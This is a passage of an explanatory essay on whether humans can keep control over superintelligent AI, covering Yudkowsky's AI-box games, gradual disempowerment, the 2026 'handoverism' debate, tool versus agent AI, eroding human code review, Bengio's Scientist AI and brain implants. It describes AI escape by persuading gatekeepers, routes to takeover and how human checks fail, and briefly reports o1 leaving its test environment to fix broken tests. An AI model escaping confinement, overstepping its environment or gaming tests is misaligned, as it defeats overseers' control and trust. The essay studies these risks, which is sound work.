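In a series of games starting in 2002, Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a text conversation, while another person played a gatekeeper who had promised not to let it out. He talked his way out in three of the five. He kept the conversations secret, and the gatekeepers had far less to lose than if they were releasing a real superintelligence, so the results show only that a determined person can sometimes persuade another adult to break such a promise.

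Requiring several signatures would offer limited protection. If ten guardians must all agree, and the machine has an independent 90% chance of persuading each, it succeeds about 35% of the time. With five separate attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 88%.

The bigger weakness is that a human slave wants to be free, while a friendly superintelligence might not. If it doesn't, it has no reason to talk the child into anything, so the third reason mostly applies to systems that are not entirely friendly. Competition is the reason that still applies when every machine is perfectly obedient, because the pressure then comes from the people who own the machines.

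### Losing control without a takeover

In the paper *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI system even trying to seize power.

They begin by asking why economies, governments and cultures serve people at all. One reason is that people vote, choose what to buy and go to court. Another is that these systems have always needed people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a song or an idea spreads only if people repeat it. That need gives people leverage, because workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire.

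AI systems could gradually remove that need. A company replaces staff with AI because its competitors have done so. As wages shrink as a share of the economy, the government collects more of its money from AI companies and less from workers, so it has less reason to listen to workers. AI systems write more of what people read and become their companions, which makes relying on them further seem natural. Each change supports the others. For example, rich companies lobby for laws that favor automation, and a government that depends on those companies will probably pass them. People might continue to vote, but their votes would have less and less effect.

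Governments in the Persian Gulf that live off oil money have needed little from their citizens in taxes and have given them little political power. But Norway was already a firm democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one. Retired people no longer work, but governments in rich democracies still spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Norway and the treatment of retired people suggest that good institutions can outlast the need for people's labour. In both cases, though, humans still staffed the government, the army and the police, and everyone in office expected to grow old.

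Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised the main objection in an online discussion of the paper. He doubts this could happen if engineers found a cheap way to make each AI system do what its user wants. People would still own the companies, and they would have excellent AI advisers that could warn them that they were losing influence and help them prevent it.

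Both points are strong, but neither is decisive. An honest adviser might tell every factory owner that automation is bad for people in general but that the owner will go bankrupt without it. Good advice to individuals doesn't solve a problem that requires everyone to act together, although AI systems might help them negotiate. Ownership is only as secure as the courts and police that enforce it. The paper describes a plausible path, but it doesn't establish that people would fail to notice or act in time.

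For Buterin, the paper fills a gap in the Star Trek argument, because its reasoning doesn't depend on a machine that wants freedom or a war between civilisations. It also complicates his preference for decentralisation. Having many companies and countries protects people against a single ruler, but competition among them drives this kind of disempowerment. Buterin partly concedes this when he says that a stable world of many rival superintelligences would still leave people as pets.

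### Whether wise guardians would be so bad

Buterin calls the world of human pets "the world I don't want to see", and many people will share the feeling, though someone dying of malaria might not. If superintelligent guardians could end disease and poverty and let people live for centuries, refusing them would let an enormous number of people die. Buterin counts the harm from delay when a drug regulator causes it, and it would be odd to ignore that harm when the reason is human pride.

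One answer is that people shouldn't have to choose between the guardians and the present. AI tools under human control might deliver most of the same medicine, perhaps more slowly. People who refused the guardians would then give up only what the guardians would add beyond those tools, which could be much less than everything the guardians offer.

Second, a friendly superintelligence may not stay friendly. The forum post *the culture novels as a dystopia* points out that some of Banks's Minds do not fully share the Culture's values. A few drift far enough from those values to go rogue, and the other Minds destroy them. So even in this utopia, the Minds have not worked out how to keep one another good, and the humans could do nothing if most of the Minds drifted together.

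Keeping the final say insures people against bad guardians. If human rule is worth 60, rule by good guardians 100 and rule by bad guardians 0, then handing over power forever is worth it only if the chance that the guardians are good, and stay good, is above 60%. If people could take power back before much harm was done, they would have little to lose by trying guardians with even a 10% chance of being good. The case against a permanent transfer is therefore much stronger than the case against a trial. But according to Buterin's Star Trek argument, people could not keep the right to take power back.

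### Species bias and worthy heirs

Someone could also call Buterin's preference for humans a prejudice. If it is wrong to favour one race over another, it may be wrong to favour one species over a wiser and kinder one.

Buterin's closing section, "We are the brightest star", gives part of a reply. He says humans are the only things we know of that sometimes make an earnest effort to care about the good. This is a reason to value humans that doesn't depend on their species, but it would apply equally to any AI system that cared about the good, and would favour one that cared more than humans do.

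A better reply is that people can want to govern themselves without thinking they are superior. Colonists who demand independence claim that people should control the government they live under. They need not claim that their own officials will be more competent than the empire's. By the same reasoning, AI systems with interests of their own might deserve some of the say in matters that affect them, though not all of it.

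Some people welcome the idea that AI will replace us. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from rewards, argued on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* in 2025 that this succession is inevitable. He gave four reasons: humanity has no single government or agreed view that could stop AI, researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain power and resources over time. He encouraged people to see succession positively. He suggested that they could take pride in the machines as humanity's offspring, though they could also choose to see them as strangers.

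Others go further. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo quotes an essay in which Ginevra Lily Davis claims that "man evolved to mine the silicon" and that humans are an intermediate step. Teslo, who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, says she has overheard people there say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them. She doesn't think the view is common.

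Sutton's last step is the weakest. Intelligence helps in gaining power, but so do numbers, weapons and arriving first, and the cleverest people in a country seldom run it. Even if succession were certain, that would not make it good, any more than the certainty of death makes death good. The comparison with offspring is also limited, because parents who hope their children will outlive them would still not accept being pushed out of the house, or killed, to make room. Nobody knows whether the machines would have experiences. If they had none, a universe full of them might contain nothing of value to anyone.

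The successor view is more attractive when it involves no killing or force. Humans might carry on living well while AI systems settled the galaxy. Buterin's premise rules out AI systems deciding the future for humans, but it gives much less reason to object if they only pursue a future of their own.

### A superintelligence that protects human choice

The hardest objection for Buterin is that a friendly superintelligence would presumably care about what people care about. If people want to make their own decisions, it could let them. It might act only as a night watchman, preventing violence and stopping anyone from building a dangerous rival, and leave everything else to human governments. It would also solve the problem of competition, because no society could gain by abandoning human control if the watchman forbade it.

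Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers what people would do in such a world. He imagines that technology has solved every practical problem, and points out that this would make far more than paid work pointless. A pill might keep people fit without exercise, and a machine might be better than parents at raising children. He calls this condition deep redundancy.

Bostrom thinks some purposes would survive. People can set themselves a goal that only their own effort can achieve, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. They can also want things from one another that no machine can supply. If your friend wants you to remember her birthday, a service that sends flowers for you doesn't fulfill that wish.

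Banks held a similar view. In an interview with Strange Horizons, he said that creativity is very important in the Culture but only at an amateur level, because people create for enjoyment and fulfilment. In his novel *Look to Windward*, a composer learns that a Mind could write music as good as his. The Mind compares him to a mountaineer whose climb was still worth doing even though he finds people at the summit who arrived by aircraft.

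This answers Leech's worry about effort fairly well, at least for people who enjoy sport, art and company. It is less satisfying for someone who wants to cure a disease, because that person wants the patients to recover and doesn't care much who cures them.

Even a superintelligence that protected human choice would not give people back the final say. If it were strong enough to protect their choices, it would be strong enough to end them, so people would make their own decisions only for as long as it allowed them to. In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, the philosopher Philip Pettit says that a slave whose master is so kind that he never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. This is probably the best version of Buterin's complaint, since it applies however well people live.

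Whether it should outweigh the benefits is a question of values, and most people have never had to answer it because no human master has been reliably kind. Someone who cares mainly about which choices people can make will be content with the watchman, but someone who agrees with Pettit will not.

### The argument over "handoverism" in 2026

In late 2026 people in the AI industry began to argue openly about these questions. They used the word "handoverism" for the view that humanity will, or should, deliberately hand the direction of its future to AI. Teslo's essay, published on 11 November, opens with an employee of a large AI company who told her that this was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other option once superintelligence arrived, and nobody could now stop it from arriving. He said that handing over was still much better than everyone dying.

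Scott Alexander defended a form of handover in an essay. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* lists the possible arrangements under discussion as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Teslo understands Alexander to prefer the last. If people had built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo asks how anyone could ever be satisfied that it was aligned, and when most of humanity would have agreed to the handover.

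On 25 November, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees close to Dario Amodei had come to believe that humans will and should hand over authority to AI safely instead of fighting to keep it. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* notes that the report relied on unnamed sources and that Anthropic disputed it. Amodei said it was absurd to suggest that he wanted this. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces his reply, in which he compared rule by AI to autocracy. He wrote that autocrats have always claimed to decide faster and better than democracies. Even if they were right, he argued, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency, and this "applies word for word against governance by AI".

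Mowshowitz found this consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. The closest he found to a contrary view was a slide in a 2023 Anthropic presentation, which he doubts the company had fully approved. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, also rejected handoverism.

Amodei distinguishes governing from doing tasks. He is happy for AI systems to drive cars, design cancer drugs and write whole programs, but he wants limits on AI systems building their own successors and would slow some uses of AI to give workers time to adapt. Kulveit and colleagues would question how well the distinction holds. In their account, people lose political power because AI systems have taken over the tasks, even though nobody voted to be governed by AI.

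OpenAI took a firmer public position. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that in early November Altman said people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence, and that this should ultimately constrain progress in AI. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* adds that he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to guard against accidental as well as intended transfers of control. Altman said he did not want to be a Labrador, an image Elon Musk has also used for humanity's place after superintelligence.

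On 30 November, Altman and Brockman set out their alternative in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would also have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, because something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control of its future.

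This closely resembles Buterin's first reason for thinking the Star Trek captain would lose command. OpenAI would address it by keeping the gap in ability small enough for people to remain in charge.

The proposal requires a way to measure the gap. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which shows how well a language model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Perplexity is a reasonable way to compare models tested on the same text, but a poor way to compare models with people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had people predict the next word and found that they did worse than even fairly small language models. AI therefore passed humans years ago by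 that measure, and a limit set "relative to people" would have to rely mostly on the other tests.

The limits would also fail if one serious competitor ignored them, as OpenAI recognises when it asks for shared standards. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon described this pressure in a comment that Mowshowitz reprints. He said it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but organisations that commit more fully to AI have kept winning, so they end up handing more of themselves over to it, whatever their original goals. This is an insider's impression, but Buterin and Kulveit describe the same mechanism.

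Commercial motives give reason to doubt some of these statements. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that Amodei accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they praise human agency while releasing products that automate more and more work. Yeni Şafak says competitors privately feared that talk of ceding control would increase political opposition to the industry. But critics can hold OpenAI to a public promise never to build superintelligence on certain terms.

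Other proposals would mainly provide time or information. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants governments to require companies to report how much of AI development they have automated. Alexander supports the joint plan with China detailed in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The researchers behind the plan think people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Teslo calls the plan the most concrete account of a handover yet written, so people would still have to decide about the handover, with ten more years to do so.

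Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, agrees with those who oppose a handover but complains that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan". He thinks every alternative he has seen is either worse or would soon collapse once a superintelligence existed, and concludes that companies shouldn't build one. Buterin shares much of his pessimism about humans staying in control. But he doesn't expect everyone to refrain from building a superintelligence, so he looks for a way to make humans capable enough to keep up, eventually by merging with the machines.

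## Building AI as tools that people steer

As a first alternative to an independent superintelligence, Buterin wants developers to build AI that people direct while it works. This needs no implants and could start with today's software. It is a sensible way to reduce the risk of misalignment, and experiments suggest that people usually do better work with AI than without it. But human direction takes time, and the delay holds back more work as AI improves, so competitors will be tempted to do without human direction.

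### How human input could make AI safer

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin writes that with the best-known AI image generators of 2023, a person typed one prompt and the model did everything else. He would prefer something closer to Photoshop, where the artist or the model makes a rough draft and the two then take turns improving it. He tried Photoshop's AI feature and found it worked quite well once he got used to it.

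Suppose someone wants a poster for a village fair. If she gives the model a single prompt, it determines the layout, colours and style, and she can only accept the result or try again. In the editor, she can reject the layout before the model builds on it. She makes the decisions that shape the rest of the poster, though the model still does most of the drawing.

Buterin thinks the same arrangement could make powerful AI safer. If people give feedback at each stage of a decision, they have less reason to leave the high-level planning to the AI, and the AI has fewer chances to act on its own in ways nobody wanted. He also mentions the Open Agency Architecture, a proposal to split an AI system's planning, actions and interpretation of the world into separate parts, with a variety of people giving feedback between them.

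Human review protects better against harms that take several steps. If a reviewer notices half of all harmful steps, a plan that needs five of them will get past her about 3% of the time, compared with half the time for a plan that needs only one. The 3% figure assumes that her mistakes are independent, so a system that had learned what she overlooks could get a five-step plan past her much more often.

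Buterin also gives a commercial reason for the approach. He thinks alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, offered developers little money in 2023, whereas tools give worried developers something to build and sell.

### From constant feedback to a steering wheel

By January 2025, in posts quoted by Bitcoinist, Buterin had described AI done right as "mecha suits for the human mind", after the giant robots that people pilot in Japanese comics. He wrote that AI done wrong creates new forms of "independent self-replicating intelligent life". Later that year he complained that a lot of AI development aimed to be as "agentic" as possible. According to MyToken's *Vitalik Buterin Criticizes Agentic AI, Calls for Editable Models and Neurotech Integration*, he said that giving people more ways to intervene improves the results as well as safety. He was much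 more excited about open-weight models with good editing functions than about models that only create things.

In February 2026 a developer called Sigil claimed, in a post that Bankless reproduced, to have built the first AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". This was almost exactly what Buterin had warned against, and two days later he replied, "Bro, this is wrong." ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* reports that he objected to "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs". EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* explains that with a longer feedback distance, an AI system runs longer before human values correct it, which makes it more likely to pursue the wrong objective.

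Buterin also supports some systems in which people don't intervene at every step. His February 2025 essay, *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*, starts from the problem that most voters in a democracy have little reason to think hard about any one decision. He suggests that people supply a small amount of carefully considered judgment, and that AI systems make a very large number of decisions that fit it as well as possible. He wants many AI systems to compete for this work so that nobody has to trust just one.

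One of his examples is dividing money among the many open-source projects that Ethereum depends on. Anyone can submit a model that estimates how much credit each project deserves. A human jury answers a small random sample of the questions about credit, and the answers to the rest come from the models that best match the jury.

This gives up some of the protection that Buterin described in 2023. If a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of the questions, a jury that checks 100 answers at random has a 37% chance of seeing no harmful ones. That matters little when each answer moves a small sum of money, but a lot if one bad answer could be a disaster. The models in his example are still tools, because each answers a limited question that people chose. If people gave an AI system only a broad objective and let it work out the plan, they would be steering an agent instead of a tool.

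His proposals for online voting come closer to that. *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a critique that promotes a rival voting system, describes his February 2026 idea of "AI Stewards". These personal agents would learn from their users' past actions and vote on their behalf in DAOs, online organisations that members run by voting. Buterin still rejects rule by AI. Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* quotes him as saying that "AI becomes the government" produces slop while AI is weak and is "doom-maximizing" once it is strong. But a member who never looks at how her steward votes has also lengthened the feedback distance, even if, as Buterin could reply, the steward answers only to her and she can correct it.

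### The price of a human check

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools will lose to agents wherever people compete. Part of the argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process speeds up when only some of its steps become faster.

Suppose a team needs 100 hours to write a report. An AI system can do the work 100 times as fast, but people keep 10 hours of it to choose the argument and check the results. The AI system does the other 90 hours' worth in 0.9 hours, so the report takes 10.9 hours and the team is about nine times as fast. If people keep only one hour, the report takes just under two hours and the team is about 50 times as fast. In general, if people keep a share *h* of the work and machines do the rest *s* times as fast, the speed-up is 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

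| Share of the work left to people | Machine 10 times as fast | Machine 100 times as fast | Machine 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 9.9 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 91 times |
| None | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |

A team that keeps 10% of the work for people gains almost nothing when its machines improve from 100 to 1,000 times human speed, because the human share limits it to ten times the speed of people working alone, while a rival that keeps none of the work for people becomes ten times faster. Human checks therefore reduce the careful team's speed by about half when machines are ten times as fast as people, and by about 99% when they are 1,000 times as fast.

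Gwern gives the example of a trading program whose human supervisor causes half the delay in its decisions. Improving the program can at most double its speed. In another example, the US Air Force has struggled to hire enough pilots to oversee its drones, and Gwern sees signs that the pressure is leading its current pilots to approve decisions without properly checking them.

The formula covers only speed, and it assumes that the machine has to wait for the person. A company with many projects can let its AI systems work on one while people check another, although it then has to pay more people. Customers may also prefer a slower product that fails less often. Gwern's own example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that suffered huge losses when its software went wrong, suggests that removing people can also hurt a company. If the law requires a human check, competitors subject to that law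 can't gain by skipping it. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the spread of agents, but thinks there will always be pressure to use them.

He also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can do everything a tool can, since it can answer questions and take no other action. It can also choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to run next, all of which can improve its answers.

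This part of the argument now looks weaker, or at least more complicated. Language models got most of their knowledge from predicting text that people had written, and they had no role in selecting that text. But companies have since trained these models to solve problems over many steps, which has made them more capable and more like agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that developers can't get docile tools just by wanting them, because training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven. It cites OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Companies also want to build agents because their customers want to use them.

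### What experiments on human-AI teams have found

Human help has already lost its value in chess. In "advanced chess", where each player works with a computer, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the programs suggested moves and people picked among them. Gwern says that by about 2007, players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes one as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

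*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar pattern across 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Teams of humans and AI beat humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but they fell 0.23 short of whichever partner did better alone. A standard deviation measures how widely individual results vary.

The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. When humans were better than the AI, the team beat both by 0.46 on average. When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people and AI tried to spot fake hotel reviews and to identify birds. People were right about 55% of the reviews and the AI about 73%, but together they managed only 69%. With the birds, people scored 81% and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that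 people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine.

Most of this evidence came from older kinds of AI, so the same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They combined 1,955 results from 420 papers and found that human-AI teams beat humans alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, teams fell 0.35 short of the better partner. This comparison is slightly unfair to teams, because choosing the better partner after the fact partly favors whichever one got lucky. Still, two largely separate bodies of research found the same pattern.

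The two reviews give some support to the kind of editor Buterin wants. In the newer one, *AutoAnalysis*, teams did better when people and AI divided the work. In the older one, teams did better at creating things, such as text and pictures, than at choosing from a fixed list of options. Neither finding is firm, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too, and the older review's average gain on creative tasks could have been due to chance.

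*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* gives a more hopeful reading of the older experiments. It re-examines all 74 papers in the 2024 review and finds that participants in most experiments were never told whether their answers were right. Teams worked somewhat better in the studies that gave this feedback. Teams that received both feedback and the AI's explanations tended to outperform either the person or the AI alone, but explanations without feedback were associated with worse results. People may therefore supervise AI better in a job they have done for years than in a short experiment.

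None of these studies measured whether human input prevents disasters, which is what Buterin cares about most. A human-AI team that scores a little lower than the AI alone could still be much safer. But he wants people to steer systems far more capable than themselves, and in the experiments human help most often made the results worse when the AI was more capable than the people. An organisation that looks only at results will therefore have a reason to remove the people.

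### Code review as the bottleneck

Software companies already face this choice. Programmers usually submit each change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year.

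By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and about 90% of pull requests were labeled as written by AI. The researchers' main estimate, which allows for changes that affected everyone in the company, is that AI raised output by 46%.

The company now had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Together, these changes imply that the number of pull requests no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The share of all pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to about 21%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

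The company never decided to remove people from the process. It set a target for output, and human review declined because of the volume, much as one would expect from the formula. The researchers found no sudden drop in quality, judging by the share of changes developers had to undo. But that measure misses many faults, and a rare, serious one might not appear for years. The company was also unusually keen on AI and gave its developers unlimited access to it, so other firms have probably moved more slowly.

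*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the open-source AI projects of 224 organisations and finds traces of AI-written code in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period studied. The true share is probably higher, because AI doesn't always leave a trace. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces, and typically a somewhat smaller share of those with them. For contributors classed as "fleet operators", the share reviewed fell below 30%. It was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI can't explain the whole gap between them and other contributors.

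AI-written code also seems to take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for code written by AI. Yet *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most open-source pull requests that people made with AI closed without explicit review. Those from people with little responsibility for the code, who probably knew it least, were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

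These records show that agents already do a large part of the work in some software projects, but they are better evidence of who wrote the code than of who planned it. An engineer who specifies a change in detail is using AI the way Buterin recommends, and one who asks an agent to fix whatever is broken is not, yet both can end up with an AI-written pull request.

### An AI without goals of its own

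Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues propose reducing the danger by building a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions about it without trying to achieve anything (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*).

The system would have two parts. A world model would generate theories that could explain the evidence and estimate how probable each one is. An inference machine would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. Suppose the world model gives a 70% chance that a patient has an infection and a 30% chance that she has an allergy. If a drug works in 80% of such infections and 10% of such allergies, the inference machine should estimate a 59% chance that it will help her.

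Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, the ability to act and goals. The Scientist AI would be very intelligent but have no goals, and it could only report probabilities. Because each question has one correct probability given the evidence, a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effect on people. A real system would only approximate this, and the researchers consider the remaining errors an important problem to solve.

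Even an honest forecast can change what it predicts. If the system announced that a candidate was sure to win an election, some of her supporters might stay at home. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking it what would happen in a world where it did not exist. They also want it to separate what is true from what people say. A model trained on many confident claims that AI will never surpass humans should treat them as evidence of what their writers believed, which may or may not be true.

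Users could still turn the Scientist AI into an agent, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. Someone could ask it what an agent with a certain goal would do next, have a simple program carry out the answer, report the result back and ask again. The Scientist AI would have no goals itself, but the whole loop would be an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes another route. When someone asks a tool for the best plan that her resources allow, that plan may be to let the tool act, because the tool is one of her most powerful resources.

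To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues would have another copy of the Scientist AI estimate how likely each question or answer is to cause harm, and withhold the answer if the risk is too high. They would use the same method to check the actions of ordinary AI agents. This would partly answer Gwern's objection, since an automatic check need not wait for a human. People would decide how much risk to accept, and the machine would apply their decision thousands of times, which is close to Buterin's idea of a steering wheel.

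The limit would have to apply to whole plans as well as to single steps. If the system allowed any action with less than a 0.1% chance of causing harm, an agent that took 1,000 actions just under that limit would have about a 63% chance of causing harm at least once, assuming the risks were independent.

A harder problem is that the check only works if nobody removes it. A company that runs the model on its own computers can enforce the check, but it then holds the kind of concentrated power Buterin distrusts. If the company releases the model with open weights, as he generally prefers, any user can remove the check and build the loop. Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures can't solve this alone, and that governments will also need laws and international treaties.

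## Brain-computer interfaces and merging with AI

Buterin doesn't expect better tools to be enough, because people operating them by hand couldn't keep up with a superintelligence. His second alternative is to join people and machines so closely that the superintelligence is partly human. Implants already let a few paralysed people speak through a computer, but more slowly than a good typist types, and little evidence suggests that a faster connection would make anyone think faster. A merged mind could probably keep up with a fast AI system only if the machine did nearly all the thinking, and it is unclear in what sense the human would then still be in charge.

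### Buterin's path from editors to uploaded minds

Buterin makes the proposal in a section of *My techno-optimism* headed "A happy path: merge with the AIs?" The first step is the editing tools described above, which let a person keep applying their judgment while the work is being done. The next is brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which Buterin expects to shorten the loop between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds, and to take much less mental effort than typing a request and reading the reply. They are meant to preserve people's ability to step in while a fast machine is still working.

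Buterin admits that the later stages "get weird". Advances in biology might improve the brain itself, making the human partner more capable too. Eventually people might upload their minds, which means copying whatever matters about a brain into a computer and running it there. An uploaded person could in principle think as fast as the machines. He adds that uploading would be the ultimate physical defence, because people could make backups of themselves. He wants the whole path to lead to a superintelligent future in which humans keep "meaningful agency over the world".

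Each stage is harder to reverse than the last. An artist can close the editor, but a patient needs surgery to remove an implant, and an uploaded person whose brain no longer exists cannot go back.

### How an implant turns brain signals into words

The best evidence of what implants can do in daily life comes from a 45-year-old man with ALS, which has paralysed him and made his speech very hard to understand. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly two years of his life with an implant.

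Surgeons placed four small arrays, each with 64 electrodes, in the part of his brain that controls the muscles used for speech. When he tries to say a word, the electrodes pick up the firing of nearby neurons. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which speech sound he is attempting. A language model then finds the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000, and the computer can read the sentence aloud in a voice modelled on how he sounded before the illness.

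The device detects attempted movements of the mouth and throat, and software predicts the intended words from them. Some predictions are fluent but wrong. One, which he rated "mostly correct", was "he was also creating a video game for killer whales".

He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, kept a full-time job, and averaged 56 words a minute. In tests where he copied sentences from a screen, the system got more than 99% of words right at about 31 words a minute, and 96.5% at about 50. His own conversation was harder to decode. He rated 53.3% of sentences as exactly right without correction, corrected another 12.9%, and accepted 26.1% as mostly correct. His carers need about 20 minutes a day to set up the equipment, which connects to his brain by wires through the skin.

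Few people have had such implants. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication* (2025), a review, found 15 studies of electrodes placed inside the brain for communication, with 29 cases in total. Another review, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* (2025), gives a record of 78 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words and 62 with a vocabulary of 125,000, both published in 2023. Since then, implants have become much more accurate and easier to live with, but not clearly faster.

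Trying to speak is tiring for someone with ALS, so *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an implant could decode words that people only imagined saying. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the system got 14% to 33% of words wrong across three participants. With 125,000 words, which two of them tried, it got 26% to 54% wrong. When the researchers asked people to think freely, for example about a favourite film quote, the output was mostly gibberish. Today's implants can pick up some words that a person says silently, but they are still far from reading a train of thought.

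### Ten bits a second

A better implant might not help as much as Buterin hopes. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that people act, perceive and think at about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

An expert typist types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist conveys about 10 bits a second. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when they copy random letters.

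Zheng and Meister cite people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded as evidence that a typist's speed isn't limited by the fingers. The player studies the cube first and then solves it without looking. There are about 2^65 possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in 65 bits. A recent record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second. Players also tend to spend about as long looking as moving. If their hands were the bottleneck, the moving should take much longer.

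The same method gives a rough comparison between implants and other ways of producing words, using one bit per character and five characters per word:

| Source of words | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing on a smartphone | 36 | 3 |
| The implant in daily use | 56 | 5 |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
| Comfortable narration | 160 | 13 |
| Language model writing 100 tokens a second | 4,500 | 375 |

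The last row assumes a plausible speed for a commercial model and counts a token, or word fragment, as three quarters of a word. Such a model writes about 80 times as fast as the man with the implant, though writing speed doesn't measure quality of thought. A company can also run thousands of copies of the model.

Elon Musk has said his implant company, Neuralink, is meant to let people be "symbiotic with AI", because communicating through the fingers is too slow. Zheng and Meister call this the "Musk illusion". They predict his brain would communicate with the computer at about 10 bits a second, and suggest he could just use a telephone.

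Their figure is approximate. Their table puts reading at 28 to 45 bits a second and recognising objects at 30 to 50, but even 50 would be tiny beside the roughly one billion bits a second that reach the eye. A more serious doubt is whether behaviour is a good guide to what happens inside the brain, because every measurement requires a person to do something or to report what she has perceived. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) accepts that a faster internal stream of plans or meanings could exist, though nobody has measured one. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports an objection from the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski that the limit fits deliberate thought but not the unconscious control of movement.

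Buterin wants human judgment to guide the machine, so deliberate thought matters most for his purposes. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the speed limit on conscious thought. He may be too pessimistic. Zheng and Meister calculate that a single neuron in the cortex can carry about 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person's behaviour, and they say nobody knows why people can follow only one train of thought at a time. If researchers found the cause, they might find a way round it, but they would have to change how the brain works, which extra electrodes alone would not do.

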